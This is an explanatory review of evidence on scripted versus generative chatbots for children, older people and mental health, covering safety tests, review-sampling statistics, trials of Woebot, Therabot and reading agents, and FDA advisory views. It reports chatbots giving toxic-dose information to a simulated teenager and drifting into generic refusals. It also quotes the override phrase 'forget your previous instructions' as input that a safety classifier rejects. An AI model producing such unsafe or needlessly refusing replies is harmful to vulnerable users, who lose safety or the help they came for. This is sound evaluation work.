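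These filters screen mainly for overt harm, such as threats or sexual content, but many worries about children and chatbots involve subtler harm. Yu and colleagues trained a model on similar conversations, and it caught 89 per cent of the risky exchanges. The published figures imply that it also flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. Only 23 per cent of exchanges in the volunteers' real histories were risky, so at the same error rates more than four in ten alarms would be false, and a parent who received them would soon stop reading them.

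Many narrow modes depend on such a filter too, including the bedtime dialogue with its safety check.

### Older people

Fan and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 on 500 risky prompts from older users. A reply counted as safe only if it acknowledged the age-related risk and avoided encouraging it. The share of safe replies ranged from 22.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 89.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seven of the ten models failed more than half the time. Most failures were partial, such as a reply that gave sound advice but never mentioned the danger of a fall.

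The chatbots often gave unsafe replies even to prompts they could identify as risky. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 95.2 per cent of the prompts as risky, yet it replied safely to only 45 per cent. Fan and colleagues then added a step in which another model identified the risk and wrote guidance for the chatbot. Every model improved, and DeepSeek-V3.2's share of safe replies rose from 39.6 to 91.8 per cent, which still left about one reply in twelve unsafe by the test's strict standard. The added step lets everyone keep typing freely, which matters for adults who have given no reason to be limited to a menu.

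### The case for content that someone can read

Better training and prompts will presumably keep lowering these numbers. The argument for narrowing would still hold, because a reviewer can read all of the fixed content but only a sample of what a model generates.

Take an interactive story that offers a child three choices at each of eight steps. There are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible routes through it. If every choice leads to a scene of its own, the writers need

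1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁸ = 9,841 scenes

and a reviewer who spends a minute on each will need about four working weeks. Most writers let the branches merge instead. If each step has only three scenes, which the child can reach from any scene in the step before, the total falls to 1 + (3 × 8) = 25, and the same reviewer finishes in under half an hour.

The child can still take 6,561 routes through those 25 scenes. If each scene depends only on the one just before it, the reviewer can check the 66 links between scenes instead of every route. There are three links from the opening and nine between each pair of consecutive later steps. Checking links isn't enough if a scene refers further back. For example, "You were brave to tell your teacher" will puzzle a child who chose not to tell anyone six steps earlier.

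A model can write the scenes if someone reads them before a child does. Saha and colleagues cite research in which staff checked all 180 AI-generated books. They doubt that such checking can continue at scale, and a reviewer who reads everything can still miss problems. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent judge the same chatbot replies, the two parents agreed only 78 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

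Reviewing every line a chatbot can say still helps a lot because it rules out the worst replies. The review article *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate used the profile of a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44 per cent of the time, including information about toxic doses of common medicines. A writer may approve a bland or badly judged line, but no reasonable writer would approve content like this.

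Restricting what a child can enter removes other risks, such as the child sharing personal information. In KORA's tests, the simulated child gave ten of the eleven apps a name, an address and details of the school day, and none of the ten warned against sharing them. A child who can only press picture buttons can't give an address. Hello Barbie lacked this protection because, although its own lines were fixed, it listened to whatever the child said.

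### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose that a proportion *p* of a chatbot's replies are bad, and that reviewers read *n* of them. If the replies are independent, the chance that the reviewers see no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean sample became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

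p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*.

In one trial of a mental health chatbot, reviewers checked 2,207 replies and found no failures. By the rule of three (3 / 2,207), the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, or some 1,400 bad replies in every million. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would require checking 300,000 replies without finding a failure.

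The calculation is also too generous, because it treats every reply as a fresh draw. Replies to the same person share that person's mood, subject and way of writing, and the model composes each one with the earlier conversation in view. Forty good replies to someone who wants help with sleep are little evidence about a user who is hearing voices. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by a *design effect*,

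1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of replies per user and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's replies are, from 0 to 1. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the 2,207 replies came from 50 users and that ρ was 0.1. With about 44 replies each, the design effect is 5.3. The sample is then worth only 415 independent replies, and the limit rises to 0.7 per cent. If each user's replies all stood or fell together, the reviewers would really have 50 observations, and the limit would be 6 per cent.

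Many trials exclude anyone at high risk of suicide, the users a provider most needs to know about, and no statistical adjustment can correct for people who were never in the sample.

### An approved reply to the wrong message

In December 2018, BBC News tested Woebot and Wysa, two mental health chatbots that relied mainly on authored replies. A reporter posed as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Neither chatbot told the user to seek emergency help. Woebot expressed sympathy and then praised the user for caring so much about connection. The BBC also found problems with how the chatbots handled messages about eating disorders and drug use. Anne Longfield, then the children's commissioner for England, said the apps were not fit for use by young people. Woebot's makers responded by restricting it to adults, and Wysa's makers promised an update.

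Reading every line in Woebot's script would not have exposed this failure, because the same reply would have been pleasant enough after a message about a quarrel with a friend. A reviewer has to judge each reply together with the message it answers, and users who can type freely can send an unlimited number of messages. Reviewers can therefore read every scripted reply but test only a sample of the messages. Scripting does limit the harm, since the chatbot can only send lines from its list. But a warm, irrelevant reply may still harm a child who is disclosing abuse.

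A fixed menu avoids the mismatch because it doesn't accept free-form messages. A child whose problem isn't on the menu still gets no help, but that failure leaves no transcript, so the menu appears safe in every test described above.

### Harm inside the permitted subject

A chatbot can do harm while staying on the topic that its scope classifier enforces. A homework helper, for example, could do a child's assignments without breaching its limits. In Herlin's tests, models scored 16 per cent on handling academic dishonesty and 14 per cent on "cognitive atrophy", KORA's term for the loss of thinking skills through letting AI do the work. These were among the lowest scores in the tests. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Google's AI Mode fully completed homework assignments for accounts set up as 11- and 15-year-olds.

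Conversations can also drift gradually from an allowed topic to a risky one. A pupil's questions about an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* can lead, each one reasonable, to the pupil's own wish to die. A classifier that judges one message at a time may miss the change if no single message clearly marks it. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of off-topic messages, and its errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 such messages will get through.

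Arif and colleagues tested something close to this with open models. They gave each simulated child a scenario and a goal, which was sometimes to push gently for an explanation unsuitable for their age, and each conversation ran for five turns. Quality often fell, particularly with the weaker models, and stating the child's age didn't slow the decline. This was mostly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, while harmful content increased little. So drift may be more likely to make a chatbot unhelpful than to make it produce harmful content. But an unhelpful reply could also be dangerous, for example if the chatbot steered the pupil with the essay back to Shakespeare.

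Some children will test the limits on purpose, and children have got around even menus of approved phrases. Saha and colleagues found that none of the 100 studies they reviewed had tested a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it. They also paired risks with countermeasures, and researchers had evaluated the countermeasure in only 14 of the 80 pairs.

### When the supplier changes the system

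The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States offered the public a chatbot called Tessa, which aimed to prevent eating disorders. Researchers had designed it to give replies written in advance, and a randomised trial had found that it reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape. Tessa became more important in 2023, when the association was closing its telephone helpline. That May, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended losing weight by cutting calories. This advice is ordinary on most websites but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa down within days.

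Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added generative AI in an upgrade, which it considered part of its contract. The association said it had not been told about the change and would not have approved it. The trial had tested a program that could say only what its writers had put in, but by then the public was using a different program under the same name. The association had reviewed the content but did not control the software that delivered it.

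A provider that rents a language model runs this risk at every update, because newer versions aren't always safer. OpenAI's scores on KORA's benchmark rose by nearly 40 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored below GPT-5.2. Grok's scores fell by about 11 points over three consecutive releases. Contracts can require suppliers to give notice of such changes, and some suppliers let customers stay on an old version for a while.

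Fixed text can go out of date. KORA found that Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been out of service since 2023. A menu written in 2022 and never checked again could give that same number to everyone who pressed the button.

### Attachment to a character with few lines

Dependence is the risk that narrowing addresses least directly, because a child can imagine most of a friendship even when the character says little. Saha and colleagues describe a child who used ChaCha, a chatbot that led children through planned phases of dialogue, and felt sad because it showed empathy but could not really return the child's feelings. They also describe a teenager who deleted Character.AI and then felt that they had abandoned the characters.

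Some kinds of narrowing may reduce attachment. A story with 25 scenes or a dialogue with a final state eventually ends, while an open-ended companion can keep replying indefinitely. A reviewer can also remove every scripted line in which the character claims to be lonely or asks the child to stay. But a company can just as easily write new scenes each week and end every one on a cliffhanger. Researchers have proposed natural stopping points, characters with limited backstories, and prompts that encourage young people to spend time with friends offline. According to Saha and colleagues, nobody has tested any of these for long enough to learn whether they reduce attachment.

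## Do scripted mental health chatbots do better or worse than generative ones?

The 2,207 replies without a failure came from a trial of Woebot, one of the two chatbots the BBC tested in 2018. By 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, had built a second version in which a language model wrote some of the replies, and the company compared the two versions. Such comparisons are rare. Most trials compare one chatbot with a waiting list or a self-help book, which can show whether the chatbot helps but not whether another kind would help more.

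*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, for which a contract research company recruited 160 adults across the United States in October 2023. The company randomly gave 79 of them the rules-based version of Woebot and 81 the partly generative one for two weeks, without telling them which they had. Both versions began by asking how the user felt. If the answer was bad, Woebot asked about the problem, checked that it had understood and led an exercise in questioning negative thoughts. If the answer was good, the user wrote down three things to be grateful for. The two versions had the same features and differed mainly in whether people or AI wrote some of the words, so the trial isolates the effect of generated text better than most comparisons do.

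### From the user's message to the model's reply

In the generative version, a user's message, such as "I've messed everything up at work" (an invented example), never went directly to the language model.

1. A concern classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having done so recently. If it found one, the software offered the user a list of helplines and kept the message away from the language model.
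2. A scope classifier judged whether the message fitted the conversation. Woebot Health had trained it on questions and answers from its own internal testing. It had to accept typing errors and requests for help, but reject gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". After an off-topic message, Woebot steered the user back to the question.
3. The software put the message into a prompt with rules that clinicians had helped to write. The model was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's own words. If it was stuck, it was to say "Sorry, let's try again" and repeat its request.
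4. A content filter from Microsoft, whose cloud service hosted the model, screened both the prompt and the reply for categories such as hate and self-harm.
5. Code checked that the reply had the required format and contained no word from a banned list. Only then did the user see it.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a history, a current mood and three negative thoughts, and saw no rule broken.

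The first check limits what the trial can show about safety. It flagged worrying language from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the rules-based group, but none of those messages reached the model, so we don't know how the model would have answered them. The check also defined worrying language narrowly, as a clear intention or a recent act, so a message like "I don't see the point any more" could have reached the model. Campellone and colleagues report how many messages the classifier flagged, but not how many it missed.

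### Similar satisfaction, fewer misunderstandings

| Measure | Rules-based | Partly generative |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (scale of 8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with Woebot after two weeks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem accurately reflected | 69% | 98% |
| Days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Exchanges | 342 | 267 |

The generative version of Woebot reflected users' problems accurately far more often than the rules-based one. After a user described a problem, Woebot restated it and asked whether that was right, and coders counted how often the user agreed. Users agreed in 286 of 292 cases with the generative version and 178 of 258 with the rules-based one. The rules-based version had to fit each problem into a predefined category, and it failed nearly a third of the time. Being misunderstood may be especially unpleasant for someone who has just confided in a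 machine.

But users' agreement is an easy test for a language model to pass. In the example that Campellone and colleagues print, the user says that the day was stressful and that they feel depressed. Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down and asks if that is right, and the user answers, "Pretty much". The model has restated the user's words in a way that is hard to disagree with, which is useful in a conversation but doesn't require much insight.

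Users were no more satisfied when they were better understood. Campellone and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had not recruited enough people to detect differences between the groups. A rough calculation from their averages gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference in satisfaction, from about 2.5 points in favour of the rules-based version to 1.5 points in favour of the generative one. A large difference is therefore unlikely, at least among people like those in the study.

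The generative group also had fewer sessions and exchanges. By the same rough calculation, both differences barely pass the usual threshold for significance, which is weak evidence when several measures are compared. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may be more efficient because users needed fewer exchanges to be understood, but its users may equally have lost interest sooner. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved.

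At the end, participants guessed which version they had used, and most apparently couldn't tell. In the generative group 66 per cent were right, compared with 34 per cent in the rules-based group. If there were only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group thought they had used the generative version.

### One reply in ten

The 81 people in the generative group averaged 266.6 exchanges each, or about 21,600 in total. The review covered all 2,207 pieces of text that the model generated. So the model wrote roughly one reply in ten, or 27 per person over the two weeks, and the rest were scripted. If Woebot often sent several messages in one exchange, the model's share was even smaller.

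The trial therefore compared a scripted chatbot with a mostly scripted one, so it does not show how an open-ended chatbot would have done. It supports a design in which people write the structure and a model writes the replies that need to reflect what the user has said. Script-Strategy Aligned Generation, the design for exercise coaching, divides the work similarly.

Two members of the study team read each generated reply and passed it if it contained no advice, diagnosis, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. All 2,207 passed, but four still concerned the reviewers. Three were replies in Spanish to one user who had written in Spanish. The paper describes these as "a guardrail break" in its limitations but counts no failures in its results. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were hungover. Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating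 memories". That reply passed because no rule forbade it, but it would be a terrible reply to someone trying to stop drinking.

Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all fifteen authors. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. Participants were in their forties on average, and only about 20 per cent were concerned about AI use, compared with 52 per cent in a national poll. The main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, is now obsolete. A current model would probably write better replies but might make mistakes that this pipeline was not designed to catch.

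### Why a non-significant result isn't a bad result

Researchers can get a larger sample by pooling trials in a meta-analysis. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, pooled 15 studies, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of generative ones. Different studies use different questionnaires, so they put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

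g ≈ (improvement with the chatbot − improvement without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If it were 5 points on a depression questionnaire, a *g* of 0.27 would mean an average benefit of about 1.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Rule-based: *g* (95% interval) | Generative: *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
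| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

Only the scripted chatbots' effect on depression is statistically significant, since its interval is the only one that excludes zero. This doesn't show that only scripted chatbots work. Both generative estimates are higher than the scripted ones, but they miss significance because they rest on so few studies that their intervals are very wide.

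An interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. With plenty of data the multiple is 1.96, but with three studies it is at least 4.3, because three results are too few to estimate well how much such results vary. The interval for generative chatbots and depression runs from serious harm to a benefit that few treatments achieve, and it contains the entire interval for rule-based chatbots. It is therefore compatible with generative chatbots being either better or worse than rule-based ones.

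The question is how the two kinds differ, so the difference needs an interval of its own. Du and colleagues calculated one. For depression, the rule-based effect was 0.095 lower, with an interval from 0.75 lower to 0.57 higher. A single trial would need to be very large to do better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two chatbots, it needs roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

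people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, that is 1,600 in each. The Woebot trial had about 80.

These studies don't show whether generative chatbots are effective, and a company that cited the 0.41 to advertise its generative product would be misusing them just as badly. The scripted result is not impressive either. The lower end of its interval is almost zero, and Du and colleagues found no significant advantage over self-help books.

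### What counts as generative?

Pooling also depends on sorting the chatbots correctly, and reviewers disagree about how to classify them. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, lists Woebot among the first generative therapy systems, although people wrote its replies. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* counts any mixture of scripted and generated text as generative, so the second Woebot would count even though only one in ten of its replies was generated.

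*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists a Chinese trial of Emohaa under both headings, understandably, because Emohaa contains two chatbots. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, one follows rules and the other combines rules with a language model, and human moderators monitor the conversations.

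Some reviews pool every kind of chatbot instead of separating scripted from generative ones. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a moderate benefit for depression (0.40) and almost none for anxiety (0.03). *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found a benefit of 0.46 for depression, but estimated that the true effect in a new setting could range from a harm of 0.58 to a benefit of 1.50. Much of that range presumably reflects differences between products, users and control groups, and knowing only that a product is a chatbot doesn't narrow it.

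### A structured therapy app against ChatGPT

Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, reports a trial of two generative chatbots that differed in structure. This comparison is closer to the choice a provider faces when it offers one model in both an open and a narrow mode.

The trial randomly assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. Forty-four were assigned nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that asks about a problem and the user's expectations, then guides them towards a small step that might help. Sixty were assigned nine conversations with ChatGPT, in which they were to treat it as a therapy chatbot and talk about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 received no intervention.

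On a 27-point depression questionnaire, scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant, though the ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests. Both were smaller than the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change that matters to a patient. Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

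The direct comparison favoured ChatMind over ChatGPT by 0.03 standard deviations, a negligible difference. But the interval ran from 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT to 0.46 in favour of ChatMind, and the benefit of either chatbot over no treatment was only about 0.45. ChatMind's structure could therefore have doubled the benefit or removed most of it, and a trial of this size might not have detected the difference.

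In the ChatMind group 39 per cent completed all nine sessions, against 62 per cent in the ChatGPT group. Kuta suggests that the fixed format may have put people off, which would be a real drawback of restricting open-ended chat. But ChatMind users also had to obtain a promotional code. The app logged their sessions, while ChatGPT users confirmed their own, so some of the gap could come from people reporting conversations they had skipped or cut short. More than a third of all participants never completed the final survey, and some came from another app owned by ChatMind's parent company. ChatMind may keep people as well as ChatGPT does, but this trial offers little evidence in its favour.

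### Therabot and the people who watched it

The best-known result for a generative chatbot comes from Therabot, developed by the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Experts then wrote new training material by hand, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Therabot was trained on this material and composes its own replies.

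The trial covered 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of one. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among the users with depression. That figure compares people with their own earlier scores, and some depressed people get better without treatment. The more informative comparison, with the waiting group, showed significantly greater improvement among Therabot users for all three conditions at four and eight weeks, according to the summary *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with Therabot.

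Staff supervised the participants' conversations with the chatbot, as Jacobson told advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), a classifier looked for signs of crisis, and staff also read every message in close to real time. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

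Thirteen corrections in roughly 27,000 messages is about one in 2,000. Woebot had no recorded failures, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be that high. The two teams also defined a bad reply differently.

The trial tested Therabot with staff supervising it. If a million people used it at the same rate, they would send 260 million messages in four weeks, and no staff could read them all. No one in the trial used a scripted chatbot, so the results can't show whether generated replies were responsible for the improvement. Spending six hours attending to one's own thoughts might help whether the chatbot's replies are scripted or generated.

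Newer pilots have kept human supervision. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) describes 125 adults who used a generative chatbot for two weeks in late 2025, with clinicians reviewing every safety alert within two hours. None of the ten alerts was serious enough to justify a phone call, but the pilot had excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Depression and anxiety scores fell, but without a comparison group, the pilot can't establish whether the chatbot was the cause. Users generally liked the chatbot but found its replies repetitive and impersonal, which are the usual complaints about scripted chatbots.

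### Teenagers are missing from the comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned adolescents to scripted and generative versions of the same chatbot. Feng and colleagues reviewed 31 trials of chatbots for adolescents and young adults, defined as people aged 15 to 39. Only three of the trials tested generative systems. Those systems had the largest average effect on mental distress overall, but the estimate for depression was too imprecise to be useful. Chatbots that retrieve approved replies had the most reliable effect on depression. The review excluded trials whose control group used another chatbot, so it would have left out any head-to-head comparison.

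In ten of the trials, young users complained about repetitive or rigid conversations, and in six they complained that the chatbot couldn't handle an open-ended or unexpected answer. These complaints matter for safety as well as comfort, because a teenager who gives up on a safe chatbot after three days gets little from it.

Work from the past few months hasn't filled the gap. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, tested a generative chatbot with artificial users and asked clinical experts to judge it. These tests are a sensible precaution before depressed teenagers use the chatbot, but they can't show whether those teenagers would get better. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study of generative mindfulness training published in November, still calls direct comparisons with existing digital formats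 "particularly scarce".

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot's makers never ran the larger trial. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the app would close on 30 June. The company had restricted the app to adults after the BBC's test, but before the closure it again had material for teenagers, on subjects such as bullying and body image.

*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Alison Darcy, the founder, blamed the product's end on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, rather than on its script. Those requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. Adding it created another problem, because the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test a product built on a language model. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would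 fall outside FDA regulation.

Joe Braidwood closed Yara, an AI therapy platform, after deciding that it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

Darcy's account suggests that companies have an incentive not to sell their chatbots as treatments. A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression has to pay for trials and wait for permission, but a company that sells a general chatbot does not, even if people use it to talk about their depression. These requirements therefore fall on the company that is more likely to have written a script and hired clinicians to check it.

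### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative mental health devices on 6 November 2025. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but no generative ones for mental health. The meeting covered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, which excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical product, a chatbot built on a language model that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could bring help sooner to people in rural or poorly served areas. They worried about invented information, missed signs of danger and performance that changes over time.

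The members wanted better evidence than any of the trials above provides. They wanted trials to use a better comparison than a waiting list, exclude as few people as possible, measure how well patients function in daily life, and report how often the device misses a safety problem. Testing should begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps. Members thought it might be important to show that a version without a clinician did as well as one with human involvement. Therabot's trial did not settle whether this is the case.

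Jacobson argued against a prescription-only approach, partly because so many people already use unregulated language models. But the committee considered over-the-counter sale much riskier than prescription, and riskier still if the chatbot also made the diagnosis.

The FDA also asked what would change for patients aged 21 or younger. Members wanted much stronger evidence, including large trials run by specialists, as well as continuous oversight by clinicians and separate designs for different ages. They were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use. But they saw a possible benefit for young people who can't see a therapist because of stigma or because their parents object, though getting a chatbot on prescription would often require those parents' cooperation.

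## Do children learn more from guided dialogue than from open chat?

Learning is easier to measure than distress. For example, after a story about three bears who break something precious, a researcher can ask a child what the bears broke. Education researchers have used tests like this to find out whether young children learn from a program that asks planned questions. One large trial with teenagers went further and compared a limited chatbot with an open one.

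### Nine questions about a seashell

Children understand a picture book better if the adult reading it stops to ask questions and responds to the answers. Researchers call this *dialogic reading*. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) programmed a Google smart speaker to do it. While the child looked at the printed book, the speaker told the story in a recorded human voice and paused to ask nine questions. Six had answers in the text, such as "What did the bears break?" (their mother's seashell). The other three required an inference or a summary.

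Children could say anything, and the software chose every reply from feedback that people had already written. It sorted each answer as correct, incorrect, "I don't know" or anything else, which included silence and off-topic remarks, and played the matching feedback. The team tested the questions on 20 children over three rounds to learn how they would answer. When the speaker asked what was going to happen with the weather, the writers expected answers like "stormy" or "rainy", but children often said that it was scary, so the team added a category for that. By the end, the software and a human coder agreed at 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

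The trial randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six to a smart speaker that asked nine questions, an adult who asked the same questions, or an adult who only read. On a 22-point comprehension test, the speaker group averaged 11.7, the group with the questioning adult 11.9, and the group without questions 9.6. The adults had to keep to the speaker's script, so this doesn't mean a smart speaker is as good as a parent who can follow the child's lead.

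The first study did not test a speaker that only reads. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) added 27 children who heard one. The other 90 appear to be the children from the first study, since the group sizes and vocabulary scores match, so the second paper extends the first but doesn't independently confirm it. The scoring also changed slightly between the two papers. The table's two columns on talk give the share of five-second segments in which a child said something.

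| Reading partner | Comprehension (out of 23) | Talk about the story | Other talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker with questions | 11.6 | 13% | 1% |
| Speaker without questions | 8.7 | 3% | 1% |
| Adult with questions | 11.2 | 18% | 2% |
| Adult without questions | 9.9 | 9% | 4% |

Questions raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation, and the benefit didn't differ significantly between the speaker and the adult. Children who listened to the speaker without questions had the lowest average comprehension.

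*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues) used the same four groups with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing. The chatbot again gave support comparable to an adult's, but going by the title, comprehension improved only for children who already had stronger language skills. This is a problem because people recommend the technology for families with little time or confidence to read aloud. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern, but they could easily have missed it, because half the children in their study had vocabularies at or above the 83rd percentile for their age.

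### When a cartoon character responds

Television characters have asked children questions for years. In *Dora the Explorer*, Dora asks a question, waits a few seconds and gives the same reply whatever the child says. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues tested whether children learn more when the character responds to what they say. They worked with the American broadcaster PBS KIDS on two 11-minute episodes of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*, each with about ten questions.

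In one episode, Elinor tries several changes to a cardboard car and then asks what made it go faster. If the child mentions its shape, she confirms the answer and explains what "streamlined" means. After a wrong answer or "I don't know", she offers options or a clue and lets the child try again before she explains. If the child stays silent, she encourages them, for example by saying "I'm really curious about what you think". If the child still doesn't answer, she explains and the episode continues.

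The analysis covered 246 children, mostly aged four to seven and nearly all Hispanic, from one school in the western United States. On a 45-point science test, children who watched the responsive version averaged 28.4, those whose Elinor gave Dora-style generic replies averaged 26.9, and those who saw the ordinary broadcast averaged 25.1. After adjustment for age, language and earlier science knowledge, the responsive group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the broadcast group and 0.16 higher than the generic group, so about half of the benefit came from asking a question and waiting.

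The evidence that the responsive version worked better than the generic one is weak. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046) after the researchers excluded four children with very low scores, and it narrowly missed significance with those children included (p = 0.06). However, the children's behaviour supports the claim. They answered 78 per cent of the responsive Elinor's questions on the first attempt, compared with 69 per cent of the generic one's. As the episode went on, they became more likely to answer the responsive Elinor and slightly less likely to answer the generic one.

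The software again agreed with a human coder at 0.88. But both sorted answers into the same list of categories, so a good answer that nobody had anticipated could be marked wrong without lowering that figure. Saha and colleagues report that other educational systems sometimes rejected valid alternative answers.

In all three of Xu's papers, children took the tests right after the story or episode, with a researcher in the room. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media* describes a newer trial that compares interactive episodes with ordinary broadcasts at home, with about 200 children aged four to eight. None of these studies includes an open-ended chatbot, so they can show that planned questions are better than no questions, but not that they are better than free conversation.

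### Do planned questions crowd out a child's own?

While children are answering "What did the bears break?", they aren't asking questions of their own, such as why bears would own a boat. Teachers and parents may reasonably worry that a program with nine questions trains children to wait for the next one, and that the tests above would not show whether children had begun to ask fewer questions themselves.

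The reading experiment offers some evidence on whether planned questions suppress children's spontaneous talk. Children volunteered remarks about the story in 9 per cent of segments when an adult only read, but in 3 per cent when a smart speaker only read. At least half of the children with that speaker said nothing about the story. Children volunteer so little when a smart speaker can't respond that planned questions have almost no spontaneous talk to suppress. An adult's questions may suppress some, since other talk fell from 4 to 2 per cent of segments when the adult asked them, a difference just short of significance.

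Xu and colleagues treat that other talk as distraction, partly because children who did more of it understood less of the story. Their example is a child who wants a snack. Presumably a child describing a real trip to the beach would also count as distracted, though many parents would consider that a good conversation.

The experiment also could not show whether child-led talk helps, because when a child asked something, the researcher answered briefly or said "okay" and avoided taking it further. The coding did not separate children's own remarks from their answers to the planned questions. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to give some children time to ask whatever they liked, with a partner who could answer, then count their questions and test what they remembered weeks later.

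In the Digital Wellness Lab's *Fellow Travelers*, Xu says that AI tools can boost children's language when they support child-led conversation. This may well be true, but the program led the conversation in the three Xu trials discussed here.

In the 2021 trial by Xu and colleagues, children gave shorter answers to the harder questions when talking to the speaker (5.8 words on average) than to the adult (7.8 words), although they spoke more clearly to the speaker. Free chat can also lead children to ask other people fewer questions. In classroom studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, pupils began asking the AI questions they would have asked classmates, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even less.

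### Questions that a model writes

Writing nine questions for one picture book took a lot of work, with three rounds of testing. *StoryBuddy* (2022) replaced the handwritten questions with a model that generates questions and follow-ups for any story. *Question Generation for Assessing Early Literacy Reading Comprehension* (2025) also matches the questions' difficulty to children from kindergarten to second grade, roughly ages five to eight. It evaluated the questions on a standard collection of fairy tales. That test can show whether they resemble good questions, but not whether children learn from them.

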